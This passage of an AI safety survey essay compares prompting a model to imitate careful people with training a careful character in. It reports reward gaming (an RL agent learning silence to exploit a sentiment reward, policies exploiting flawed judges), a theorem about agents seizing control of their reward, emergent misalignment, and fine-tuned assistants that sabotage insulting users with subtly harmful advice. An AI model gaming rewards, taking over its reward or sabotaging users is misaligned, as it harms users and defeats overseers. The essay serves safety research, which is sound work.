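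The agent incurs this penalty only once, however long it keeps maximizing afterwards. It can imitate the humans until a suitable event occurs, without using up its budget before then. The bound doesn't depend on the humans' actual character, so the theorem holds even if they would never behave as the maximizing agent does.

More data helps very little, because the number of trusted actions k doesn't appear in the bound and a longer record matters only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The passage of time alone supplies simple new events. For example, reaching the billionth step is new when it happens and takes few words to describe. Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep encountering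 road conditions that their enormous datasets don't contain.

Quantilizing still protects better than a KL budget here. If the best-scoring policy has a base probability of one in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 selects it about once in ten million draws. But this protection would also fail if q were close to one in a billion.

The theorem is alarming only if a near-maximal score is dangerous, and Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier work for that premise. Their main worry is an agent that takes control of its own reward and keeps humans from interfering. They admit that Solomonoff induction isn't a realistic algorithm, but defend it as a model of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning. They argue that a problem with it may also arise in real systems as those systems become more careful.

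### The silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained predictor that was close to the state of the art at the time. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

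The usual way to discourage drift is a fixed penalty for each token. With that penalty, the researchers' agent either found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty or never learned anything. They therefore built an agent with a fixed total KL budget per conversation, measured from Mixtral's predictions of the teacher's lines. They tried budgets of 10 and 20 nats, or about 14 and 29 bits.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and once both sides had fallen silent, Mixtral predicted more silence. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty turns, and staying silent after that used almost none. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns, which used budget only at the switch. With 10 nats, it didn't have enough budget to change the spacing or make the silence reliable,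 but it used nearly all of it trying and partly succeeded.

The researchers used GPT-3.5-turbo to judge pairs of transcripts. It chose the base model over the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of pairs, and over the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. It chose the 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent in 82.3%. So each increase in the budget made the teacher worse by the judge's standard, while the agent earned more reward.

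They also retrained the agents on conversations twice as long, with the same total budget. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though a smaller budget per token might be expected to keep the teacher closer to normal. A developer who watches only the average divergence per token could therefore miss a complete change in behavior.

The teacher's silence could be a gap between the model's prediction and real people, or it could be something real teachers do. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behavior near-certain if the base model gives it a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, though they did not measure this. Web text does contain damaged transcripts and templates with blank turns,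 and Mixtral may have learned silence from those. Even if it did, a user who wanted a careful teacher would be no better off.

In Cohen and colleagues' theorem, the dangerous policy is simple because "maximize this score" is a short description. They acknowledge that their experiment didn't verify this step, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the score. They also say that the model and the training were too weak to show the predicted failure directly. The experiment did show that an optimizer can, with little penalty, push a predictor into simple behavior that its human sources would probably not show. Cohen and colleagues didn't compare different openings, so we don't know whether a prompt describing a conscientious teacher would have increased the penalty for silence.

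Commenters on a forum post with the paper's title, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, compared the result to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that cause a classifier to mislabel them. One suggested checking the text at several scales, since a conversation that looks probable token by token may look very odd when summarized. This check might have caught the silent teacher, but nobody in the discussion had tested it.

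*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) later reported an experiment in which a model trained without a KL penalty exploited its grader 49.8% of the time under its training prompt. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the exploitation, but it also kept the model's accuracy within 3 points of where it had started, so the training achieved little. This trade-off is much like the one Jermyn described.

### Why reading samples doesn't reveal the problem

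Reading a prompted model's output before optimizing can reveal little about whether the model is safe to optimize. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple case. A base model gives bad answers with a small probability ε, and an automated judge mistakenly scores each of them γ higher than a good answer. Optimizing with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every answer by e^(β × score), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A larger β means a weaker penalty.

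Suppose ε is one in a thousand and β × γ is 10. The odds of a bad answer rise by a factor of about 22,000, and the share of bad answers rises from 0.1% to 96%. Someone who had read 300 samples beforehand would have had a 74% chance of seeing no bad answers. The judge would also have looked accurate on average, because its errors fall on answers that almost never appeared in those samples.

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose having experts rate answers from a model that has already been optimized against the flawed judge, sampled with extra weight on the rarer answers. They then use the ratings to correct the judge before the real training run. On clinical notes, and on a test of whether a model flatters its user, this reduced exploitation of the judge, while corrections based on ordinary samples from the base model didn't. The method assumes that the judge is already roughly right, which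 usually can't be verified. It also corrects only the judge's score and doesn't change the prediction of the careful person.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues would rather repair the prediction, using a method from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The method replaces "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator keeps a list of plausible models of the human and uses the lowest probability that any of them gives for each action. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the human to choose.

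Suppose two models are plausible. One gives actions X, Y and Z probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and the other gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The imitator takes X 50% of the time and Y 30% of the time. It never takes Z on its own, and it asks the human the remaining 20% of the time.

A model is on the list if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models ranked at or above it. If the true model of the human starts with weight w, the chance that it stays on the list forever is at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in a hundred million, that chance is at least 99%.

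As long as the true model is on the list, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. This closes the gap in the earlier argument, because an agent within b bits of the imitator must also be within b bits of the human. The twin hypotheses may still be plausible, but they no longer matter, since the imitator gives an action zero probability if any model on the list does. Similarly, if a quantilizer's base probabilities never exceed the human's, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it is for the human.

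An imitator that asked all the time would be useless. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking, over all time, has a finite upper bound, so it asks less and less often. But with the figures above, the bound is over 10³¹, which would allow the imitator to ask at every step for longer than any project could last.

It did far better in a toy simulation. A travel agent chose restaurants for three fussy clients, and the imitator had about half a million possible models of the agent's taste. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or on roughly 4% of the steps when a client needed a recommendation. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

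The toy problem was easy because the researchers could list every possible model, including the true one. The theorems require the true model to be among the candidates, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that a computer model of a real person will never match that person exactly. Choosing α also requires an estimate of the true model's initial weight, and they give no general advice on how to get one.

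Nobody knows how to compute the imitator for language models, so Cohen and colleagues report no experiments on their remedy. Training several models and taking the lowest probability any of them assigns might be a start. They are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. Networks trained on the same text could all make the same mistake.

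The remedy also limits what an agent can achieve. A commenter on the forum post objected that the plan works "right up until you want to use an AI" for something you couldn't do yourself. Another argued that people can judge results far beyond the point where they can judge methods, and would happily reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps they would never have taken. A third commenter wasn't convinced that rewards extend to new situations any better than a sense of normal behavior does. Cohen and colleagues accept the limitation and aim for an agent that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic.

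### Versions that could be built

Researchers have since looked for methods that let an agent abstain or ask for help when unsure, without the impossible computation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, drops the list of models. Its agent asks a mentor for help whenever its situation is too unlike any it has had help with before, on the assumption that what works in one situation works in similar ones. The paper proves that the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's while its requests for help become rarer, even if some mistakes are permanent.

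The proof relies on a measure of how similar two situations are, and its guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If describing a situation takes n dimensions, the total shortfall over T steps can grow like T raised to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). The exponent is 0.75 for n = 1 but 0.995 for n = 100, which is barely better than falling short at every step. Describing a research plan would probably take far more than a hundred dimensions.

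*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes an algorithm that works with existing language models. It uses k models, at least s of which should be safe, though nobody has to know which. The algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and finds the probability that each model gives to that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, it returns nothing.

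Suppose two of three models are safe, and a planted answer has a probability of 1% under the unsafe model and 0.01% under each of the others. If the algorithm draws that answer, it accepts it only about 3% of the time. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models, under any definition of "unsafe". Like the cautious imitator, the method relies only on answers that several models could have written.

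But it needs real overlap between the models, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may have very little. Two models can word the same sensible plan differently, so that each gives the other's version a tiny probability. The guarantee is also relative to the safest models, so if each of them imitates a careless author 1% of the time, the combination can too.

Two contributors to the 2024 paper have since moved away from imitation. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) worry that a model trained to continue human text will also pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Their predictor would treat most of its training text as claims people made, and would estimate separately whether each claim is true. A user could then ask whether a plan would cause harm, rather than what a careful person would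 write about it. A surrounding program would withhold any answer whose predicted risk of harm was too far above the risk of staying silent.

They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor of this kind if dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and training doesn't favor them. The predictor is still a design, and they specify what the step that turns raw text into claims must achieve without giving a finished algorithm for it. They also leave open whether the data would be enough to recognize the relevant dangers, and whether an agent built on top of the predictor would be safe.

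## The view that the careful character should be trained in, not prompted for

Each prompt has to pick out the right author with only a few words of evidence. AI companies mostly train the model further instead, until it answers as one character by default, whatever the user types. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its predictions become the reward for training the original model.

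Supporters of training the character in see two advantages over prompting. Training can draw on hundreds of thousands of examples of how the character behaves, and it can select for properties that no fixed wording expresses. Both advantages depend on a mathematical argument that training and prompting are much more alike than they first appear.

### Training as a kind of conditioning

RLHF usually comes with a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what the penalty does. Write π0 for the starting model, π for the trained one, r(x) for the reward of a text x, and β for the weight of the penalty, so that a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began. Training tries to maximize

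J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π‖π0)

where the first term is the average reward of the texts that π produces. Now define a target distribution

π*(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π0(x)) + β log Z. Put that into J and the π0 terms cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term is a constant. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So the best possible trained model is π*, the starting model with each probability multiplied by exp(r(x)/β) and rescaled.

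Bayes' rule has the same form, so Korbak and colleagues treat the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as evidence. In the maintenance notes example, one revealing sentence raised the careful authors' share from 20% to 86%. Suppose raters instead give every careful note one point more than every hasty one. With β = 0.31, training multiplies the odds of a careful author by exp(1/β), or about 25, which produces the same 86%. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and only one note in 5,500 comes from a hasty author. Real raters see only the note, so a hasty note that looks careful gets the same boost.

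Without the penalty, the parallel no longer holds. The best model would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse.

Jermyn reads the formula the same way and argues that it covers more than prompting. A reward can imitate any prompt by giving a large bonus for each required word in its required place, and as the bonus grows, training approaches ordinary prompting. But a reward can also favor text that never involves violence, and no fixed string of words has that meaning. A commenter objected that one can ask for such text and mostly get it. Jermyn's claim was about what a prompt strictly fixes, and he agreed that enough filtering of the output could impose any condition, though it would waste samples.

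The formula also implies a cap like the quantilizer's. If rewards run from 0 to 1, Z is at least 1, so no text becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely as before. A β of about 0.22 gives a cap of roughly 100, the same as quantilizing at q = 0.01. But the cap is relative to the pretrained model, which still imitates all kinds of internet authors, and it is guaranteed only if training reaches the exact optimum.

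### What a reward can and can't condition on

Jermyn's first limit is practical. Training samples texts and rewards the good ones, so the desired property has to be easy to evaluate and not too rare. For example, a text that opens with the factors of some huge number is easy to check, but the model would almost never produce one to reward. An excellent research plan may also be too rare, and it is much harder to check.

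Jermyn worries more about the other limit, which is that a reward makes the model treat certain texts as more likely without indicating why. A reward for positive sentiment, for example, could make text about people helping each other more probable, or it could imply a world with little social trust and make the same text less probable. The two resulting models could score equally well in training and behave very differently afterwards, and nobody knows how to tell in advance which one training will produce. A prompt can be ambiguous too, as with the news that Evan Hubinger had left the Bay Area, but its author can at least read all the evidence it gives the model.

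The evidence that training produces a careful character is mostly that raters approved of the results. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which hired raters agreed with the researchers 77% and 63% of the time. They also admit that their theory doesn't explain some regularities of RLHF, such as why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

### Selecting one character from many

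The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is a guess at how models infer the reasons behind the behavior they are trained on. On their view, a model learns many characters in pretraining, and later training selects the Assistant from among them. To predict what a training example will do, they suggest asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request, because they think training on the example makes the Assistant more like that sort of character.

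In the notation of the author distribution, training on an answer y to a request x multiplies the weight of each character z by p(y|x,z). This explains why a model trained to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Few competent, well-meaning programmers slip security holes into a stranger's code, so each example shifted weight toward malicious characters. When researchers changed the requests to ask openly for insecure code, the wider misbehavior went away. Helpful and malicious programmers would both comply with such a request, so the examples no longer shifted weight toward the malicious ones.

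Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to confidential instructions. They advise developers to train an assistant to say that it can't disclose its instructions, and never to deny knowing them. Both answers protect the secret, but training on the denial gives the model evidence that the assistant is a character who lies.

Studies of models' internal activity support the same conclusion. Marks and colleagues describe an "Assistant axis", a direction in that activity that tracks how assistant-like the current character is. The axis exists before any assistant training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional human types. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) identifies a "toxic persona" feature that most strongly controls the broader misbehavior that emerges when a model is trained on narrow bad examples. Marks and colleagues note that this feature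 also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior, which is easier to explain if the bad training had switched the model to an existing character than if it had built a new one.

Other evidence fits this account less well. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 computed internally that it was, answered that it wasn't, and then reversed its answer. Strings of near-gibberish can make a model comply with harmful requests, though no character would find them persuasive. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to a model portraying the Assistant badly. That may be right, but an account that can explain any strange behavior this way is hard to refute. Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether the Assistant is the only source of goal-directed behavior in these systems. If the underlying model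 had its own goals, a careful character would be a poor guide to what the model might do.

### Raising the character during pretraining

If later training can only select from the existing cast, it makes sense to put a suitable character in the cast beforehand. A forerunner of this idea, conditional pretraining, attaches preference scores to the pretraining data. A scoring model rates each passage, developers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it, and the model learns to predict text given its marker. At the end, a user asks for text that follows the "good" marker:

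p(x|good) = p(x) p(good|x) / p(good)

This is again a Bayesian update, but the model learns it by next-token prediction, with no reward to maximize. It resembles the date and address tags that Hubinger and colleagues wanted, except that the tag records a judgment instead of a fact. The model still learns from the bad text, so it can still produce it. *Aligning language models at Anthropic* includes a forum discussion about whether to delete the "bad" marker from the finished model, so that anyone who wanted that mode would have to rediscover it.

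Markers of this kind identify acceptable text without showing how the desired character thinks. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to show that thinking too. From about 500 million documents, they selected everything that a classifier rated as harmful and an equal volume of harmless text, together about a tenth of the documents. They inserted into each selected document a short first-person reflection, 53 tokens on average, that considered the preceding passage in the light of a written constitution. A language model wrote the reflections, and a special marker indicated the change of speaker. The researchers later used the same marker to introduce the assistant's replies, so that the assistant would inherit the reflecting character. They call this step persona binding.

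The experiment compared five models. One saw the reflections throughout pretraining ("from token zero"), another only in the final stage, and a third in both. The other two saw no reflections, and for one of them the text of the harmful documents was excluded from learning. The first two models trained on the same set of predicted tokens, so any difference between them came from timing. All five were then trained as assistants on the same 300,000 conversations.

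The early models followed the constitution best. They also chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, such as whether to conceal fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. Adding reflections only at the end of training did not improve these choices. On these dilemmas, early reflections outperformed late ones by about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and by 19 points in one with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. The early models ranked truthfulness and justice highest among their values, while the rest favored learning and creativity.

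Late reflections worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into helping with something harmful. The benefits shrank when the assistant training used ordinary answers that didn't match the character. So even a character present from the first token needs later training to make it show in the assistant's answers.

These models are small by current standards, and two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, especially since the amount of data grew with model size. The dilemmas also measured only which of two options a model gave more probability to, not whether it would act carefully over a long piece of work. Still, this is better evidence than anyone has produced for a prompt alone, because the researchers varied one thing and tested the result on unfamiliar cases.

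### Characters absorbed from stories

The persona selection model suggests that an assistant that identifies as an AI will behave like the AIs in its training data. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments in which the assistant behaved like ordinary people. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about one person helping another. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help starts insulting the helper, who stays friendly but begins giving subtly harmful advice. The researchers then had ordinary conversations with the assistant about topics such as cooking, money and home safety.

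After training on a set of stories, fewer than 2% of them about sabotage, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it partway through. It never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite. After an insult, the rate was 0.9% with training on harmless stories alone and 0.3% with no extra training. A second model, Kimi-K2.6, showed the same pattern, although it sometimes gave bad advice after an insult even without the sabotage stories, apparently because it treated the insult as a rejection of its earlier, safer advice.

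The assistant also picked up traits that no character stated. In another set of stories, a helper gives good advice about spreadsheets, but details in the narration, such as fingers pausing over the keys, hint at distaste. After training on these stories, the assistant was less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks when offered an alternative.

Which characters the assistant copied depended on how closely they resembled it. In one experiment, when told not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive characters started talking about crows. The assistant mostly talked about bees, but it leaned toward crows when instructed to be dismissive. It also copied people from elite universities more than otherwise identical people from less famous ones, though nobody had trained it to think of itself as a graduate of any university.

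*Story Imprinting* suggests that the influence of purely human characters may conflict with the persona selection model. I think this influence is a problem for only part of the model.

The assistant is already close to helpful human professionals on the Assistant axis, so similarity of character may matter more than the label "AI". If so, training on stories about careful people should help make the assistant careful, provided those people resemble it in other ways.

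### Human demonstrators and internet text

Some researchers who favor prompting think this training throws away the best feature of a pretrained predictor. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, disputed this in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Christiano thought it "probably false" that RLHF was less safe than conditioning for equally useful models, suspected that the difference was small, and called for experiments.

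A commenter who had been planning a post against RLHF replied that a conditioned model is safe because its answers are still weighted by what is likely in the real world. Training a model to be polite, the commenter argued, makes it predict a world like ours "but nicer". Politeness is connected to everything else about how people behave, so the training also changes the model's other predictions in ways nobody can foresee.

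Christiano answered that almost all the differences already appear with supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to predict answers written by people hired to demonstrate good ones. He couldn't see what safety property "predict internet text" had that "predict human demonstrators" lacked, and said the idea felt like "magical thinking". It seemed to him radically less safe to condition internet text on a future AI having written it, or on an action leading to some desired result, than to predict demonstrations in a lab. He did grant one version of the worry, which is that a model trained to produce whatever evaluators like may find outputs that win high ratings by manipulating them.

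The commenter accepted that the argument also applied to supervised fine-tuning but still worried, without much confidence, about unforeseen side effects. Another participant agreed with Christiano about demonstrators and thought the danger came from training that no longer teaches the model to make calibrated predictions of anyone. This participant argued that such training may bias the model's own computations toward a goal, whereas a pure predictor can portray a deceiver without being one. Christiano asked what practical difference this would make and thought it was anthropomorphic to describe a model as "fighting" its user.

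Christiano has the stronger argument about demonstrators. A known group of people working on known tasks under supervision matches a careful human policy much more closely than the internet does, and a developer can check who they are and how they work. The argument doesn't apply to reward training, which selects for approval and can favor answers that none of the demonstrators would have written.

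### A character without a track record

The argument for imitating careful people is that they have seldom caused catastrophes. A trained character has no such record, because it isn't a prediction of any identifiable person. Minder and colleagues describe the usual assistant as an interpolation of whatever voices the training text contained. Their replacement is a character that one language model wrote and another learned.

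Marks and colleagues deliberately move further from human models. They want an assistant that is comfortable with being switched off, can coordinate with many copies of itself, and doesn't mind lacking lasting memory. No human has ever been in that position, so human history can't show how a person with those traits would behave. Knowledge of human psychology may still help predict the character's behavior, since the character draws on human material. But a quantilizer's guarantee requires a figure for how often the character would do something disastrous, and knowledge of human psychology doesn't provide one.

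Minder and colleagues answer that a developer can write down the character's values, train them in and measure whether the training worked. Nobody can do that with an unknown author whom a prompt happens to select. The developer can also test one character at length, instead of testing a new mixture of authors for every prompt. Wang et al. add that the activity of the toxic persona feature can predict whether a model will misbehave, so the developer's checks need not depend on behavior alone.

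Testing can miss failures that are rare or that have hidden triggers. *Story Imprinting* reports no sabotage in 720 polite conversations with each copy of the model whose training included 100 sabotage stories, yet the copies sabotaged about one time in six after an insult. Even without triggers, 720 clean trials show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.4%. Showing that it is below one in a million, the rate assumed earlier for careful authors, would take about three million trials without a failure. Looking inside the network might reduce the testing needed, but Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may mostly find the features a model kept from pretraining and miss those that later training created.

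## How precisely a prompt can select careful authors

Unlike a trained character, careful people have a track record. Prompting keeps this advantage only if the prompt selects such people. Supporters and critics of prompting agree that context changes the author distribution, but disagree about whether it can narrow the distribution to people who are careful or only to people who sound careful.

In the maintenance notes example, careful authors wrote 20% of the notes. Suppose that another 10% come from hasty authors who write in a careful style, and the other 70% from plainly hasty authors. Hasty authors with a careful style are just as likely as careful authors to write "I haven't tested this on the old machines". After that sentence, careful authors make up 61% of the distribution, hasty authors with a careful style 30%, and plainly hasty authors 9%. More sentences of this kind can get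 rid of the plainly hasty authors, but they can't raise the careful share above two thirds, because they don't distinguish careful authors from hasty ones with a careful style.

### Predicting one speaker

Kang and colleagues tested how well models predict what a particular speaker says next. They took real conversations, stopped each one just before a person's turn, and had models write that turn eight times. The conversations came from Reddit threads, chats between people and AI assistants (WildChat and LMSYS), and dialogues in which people plan trips or make bookings together (MultiWOZ and DialOp). The researchers compared seven pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. All the models received the conversation so far and, for trips and bookings, a description of the speaker's goals. The researchers also told the instruction-tuned models to continue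 as the user.

One of their measures is perplexity, which captures how surprising a model finds a text. A perplexity of 13 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. If a model predicts people well, their actual words should surprise it about as much as its own. Another measure, MAUVE, compares a large set of human replies with a large set of model replies and gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the two sets are indistinguishable. These are the results for one pair, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters:

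| Conversations | Base model: perplexity of human / own text | Instruction-tuned: perplexity of human / own text | MAUVE: base / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 12.9 / 16.5 | 32.2 / 2.8 | 0.97 / 0.77 |
| WildChat | 3.8 / 7.4 | 5.9 / 2.5 | 0.97 / 0.50 |
| LMSYS | 3.5 / 6.2 | 12.6 / 2.2 | 0.95 / 0.60 |
| MultiWOZ | 5.1 / 6.3 | 20.1 / 1.7 | 0.71 / 0.75 |
| DialOp | 12.3 / 8.1 | 57.3 / 2.5 | 0.56 / 0.40 |

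The instruction-tuned model predicts its own replies very well and human replies poorly. The gap is much smaller for the base model, though it often predicts human text better than its own. The conversations are public, so some of them may have been in the models' training data. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) reach the same general conclusion about base models in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*.

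The base model's lowest MAUVE scores are on trip planning and bookings, the two collections most like work. On bookings, the instruction-tuned model scores slightly higher than the base model. These two collections were also smaller, which makes their scores harder to compare with the others. Still, near-perfect scores on casual chat don't show that a base model imitates people equally well when they are working on a task.

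Kang and colleagues call narrowing the mixture to one speaker "binding" a persona. They conclude that a short sample of someone's dialogue can do this but a short list of traits can't. The claim about traits is convincing, but they didn't test it. Every model received the real conversation, and no run replaced it with a list of traits or a stranger's conversation. MAUVE couldn't have detected the difference, because it is computed only from the pooled replies. Giving each Reddit user's reply to a different user would leave the score unchanged. Perplexity does depend on the particular conversation, but a model can also lower it by picking up the topic and general tone.

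An instruction-tuned model can overuse a description it is given, as an example from the trip-planning data shows. The traveler had a list of private preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID, and both the base model and the instruction-tuned model received it. When the other speaker opened by asking how they were, the real person and the base model just said they were fine. The instruction-tuned model said so too, then immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across model families, instruction-tuned models expressed three to seven times as many preferences per turn as people or base models did. An instruction-tuned model told that it is careful might likewise talk about being careful far more than a careful person would.

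Kang and colleagues also had a base model write several candidate replies and an instruction-tuned model choose one without editing it. This is close to the rough quantilizer described earlier, with plausibility as the score. On bookings, with the same model choosing, this method raised MAUVE from 0.67 to 0.87 for one base model and lowered it from 0.71 to 0.40 for another. So even light selection by a sensible judge can make the output less like what people would say.

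All of these measures concern style and conversational habits, so they don't show whether a model prompted to act as a careful person would make that person's decisions. Kang and colleagues add that models have trouble "unknowing" things their simulated speaker wouldn't know, and make typical human mistakes less often than people do. These differences could be a drawback, because a careful person's habits developed around that person's own knowledge and blind spots, and may not suit a model with different ones.

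### How far an assigned persona reaches

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, measured how much of a persona shows in a model's writing. They simulated a social network with five chat models, using 43 personas from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They gave each model a persona's name, biography and up to five earlier posts, then trained a simple classifier to identify the persona from the words in a new post. The classifier was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance.

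The persona affected the writing, but the underlying model affected it much more. A similar classifier identified which of the five models wrote a post with 92% accuracy, and with 90% accuracy for personas it had never seen. The study measures word choice, which depends partly on subject matter. An agent whose biography mentions economics will probably write about economics, and a classifier can use that to identify the agent without detecting anything like a personality. The personas also belonged to AI agents, so the study can't show how closely a model would match a real person.

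Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied opinions and choices instead. They changed one of 57 attributes at a time, such as a person's stated tolerance for risk, and measured how far this shifted a model's preference between two answers. They tested seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, before and after further training.

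The simplest possibility is that training multiplies every persona effect by the same number. If x is an attribute's effect in the base model, its predicted effect after training is then

ŷ = g·x

with one g for all attributes. Zhou and colleagues compared this with a rule that has a separate multiplier for each combination of attribute and type of question. On new questions, the detailed rule was reliably better in two of the seven pairs, though the improvement was modest. In one of these, OLMo-3, the first stage of training strengthened 157 of 171 combinations but weakened the effect of gender on every type of question.

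These patterns rarely carried over to other models. When the researchers reused one pair's detailed multipliers for another, adjusting only their overall strength, the predictions were worse than the simple rule's in 40 of 42 cases. When they reworded the prompt, multipliers fitted to the new wording did better than the old ones in all six pairs tested, although changing only the examples often did little harm. A user who has checked how "risk-averse" affects one model's choices therefore has to check again after changing the model or the wording.

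A model can respond strongly to a persona without imitating it accurately. In a separate comparison with human surveys, the model that responded more strongly to personas sometimes matched people's answers less well. Correcting its overconfidence removed most of this disadvantage, but the model still made mistakes about which groups were more likely to give a particular answer.

### Choosing a careful persona and acting on it

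*R²A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to measuring caution. Its prompt describes a professional who is accountable for final outcomes, asks for missing information, admits when a task can't be done, points out false premises, and holds a position unless better evidence appears. The prompt also limits this caution. For example, if nothing is missing, the professional should get on with the task.

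Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of mixture as Kang and colleagues and split failure into two parts. There is a selection gap when the prompt brings out the wrong sort of person for the task, and a realization gap when it brings out the right sort but the model imitates them badly. Suppose a perfect imitation of the ideal person would score 90 on a task, a perfect imitation of the people the prompt selects would score 75, and the model scores 70. The selection gap is then 15 points and the realization gap is 5. In practice nobody can observe the ideal person or a perfect imitation, so the experiments measure only the combined result.

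The prompt improved the model on 6 of 12 tests and made it worse on the other 6. On math problems with a hidden contradiction, accuracy rose from 20% to 38%. When a conversation lacked necessary information, the model asked for it 82% of the time, up from 71%. But when the conversation had enough information, the model answered correctly 54% of the time, down from 73%. On a test of excessive refusals, it rejected 70% of requests, up from 21%.

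The researchers then asked the model 672 questions, only some of which called for caution. The prompt raised its success rate from 58% to 69% where caution was needed and lowered it from 86% to 71% where it wasn't, so the average of the two rates fell by about 2 points. The prompt made the model cautious more often but no better at recognizing when caution was needed, which is a large part of being careful. Zhang and colleagues tried 164 variations of the prompt and found a similar tradeoff. A model they trained on the persona and then on task feedback reached 75% where caution was needed and 82% where it wasn't, a combination that none of the prompts achieved.

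This result favors training over a fixed description, but it is limited evidence against prompting a base model. The model, Qwen3-8B, had already been instruction-tuned. A larger model in the same family showed the same even split of gains and losses. The prompt also described what kind of person the model was, without including any of that person's work. The tests mostly measure caution in answering questions, where a mistake has no consequences.

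### Distributions that prompts struggle to produce

Some outputs may be hard to get from any prompt. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) chose target probabilities for the next token and searched for prompts that would make a model produce them, using four models from GPT-2 to Llama3-8B. They tried both ordinary tokens and "soft" prompts, which are strings of numbers that needn't correspond to words and so give the search more freedom.

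Target distributions were easy to match when they put almost all the probability on a few tokens or spread it almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. Those in between were the hardest, even for soft prompts. Untrained networks showed the same pattern, so it doesn't seem to come from the training data. Targets that a language model had produced were much easier to match, even when they came from a different model.

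The last result makes the limit less worrying for careful authors, because most of the hard targets were random and a careful person's next word is probably much closer to what a language model would predict. But Wang and colleagues tested single tokens, not whole plans. They also measured success by KL(target‖output), so a prompt could score very well and still leave a small chance of a disastrous action, which an optimizer can exploit.

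### Evidence from the work itself

Careful work in the prompt should be stronger evidence of a careful author than a description is, because careless people can claim to be careful more easily than they can produce careful work. This evidence can also accumulate. Suppose 20% of authors are careful, and a careful author is twice as likely as a careless one to check for some unusual input. One such check raises the careful share to 33%. Twelve independent checks multiply the odds that the author is careful by 4,096, leaving about a 0.1% share of careless authors. In the earlier calculation, this was roughly the level at which careless authors stopped being the main source of risk.

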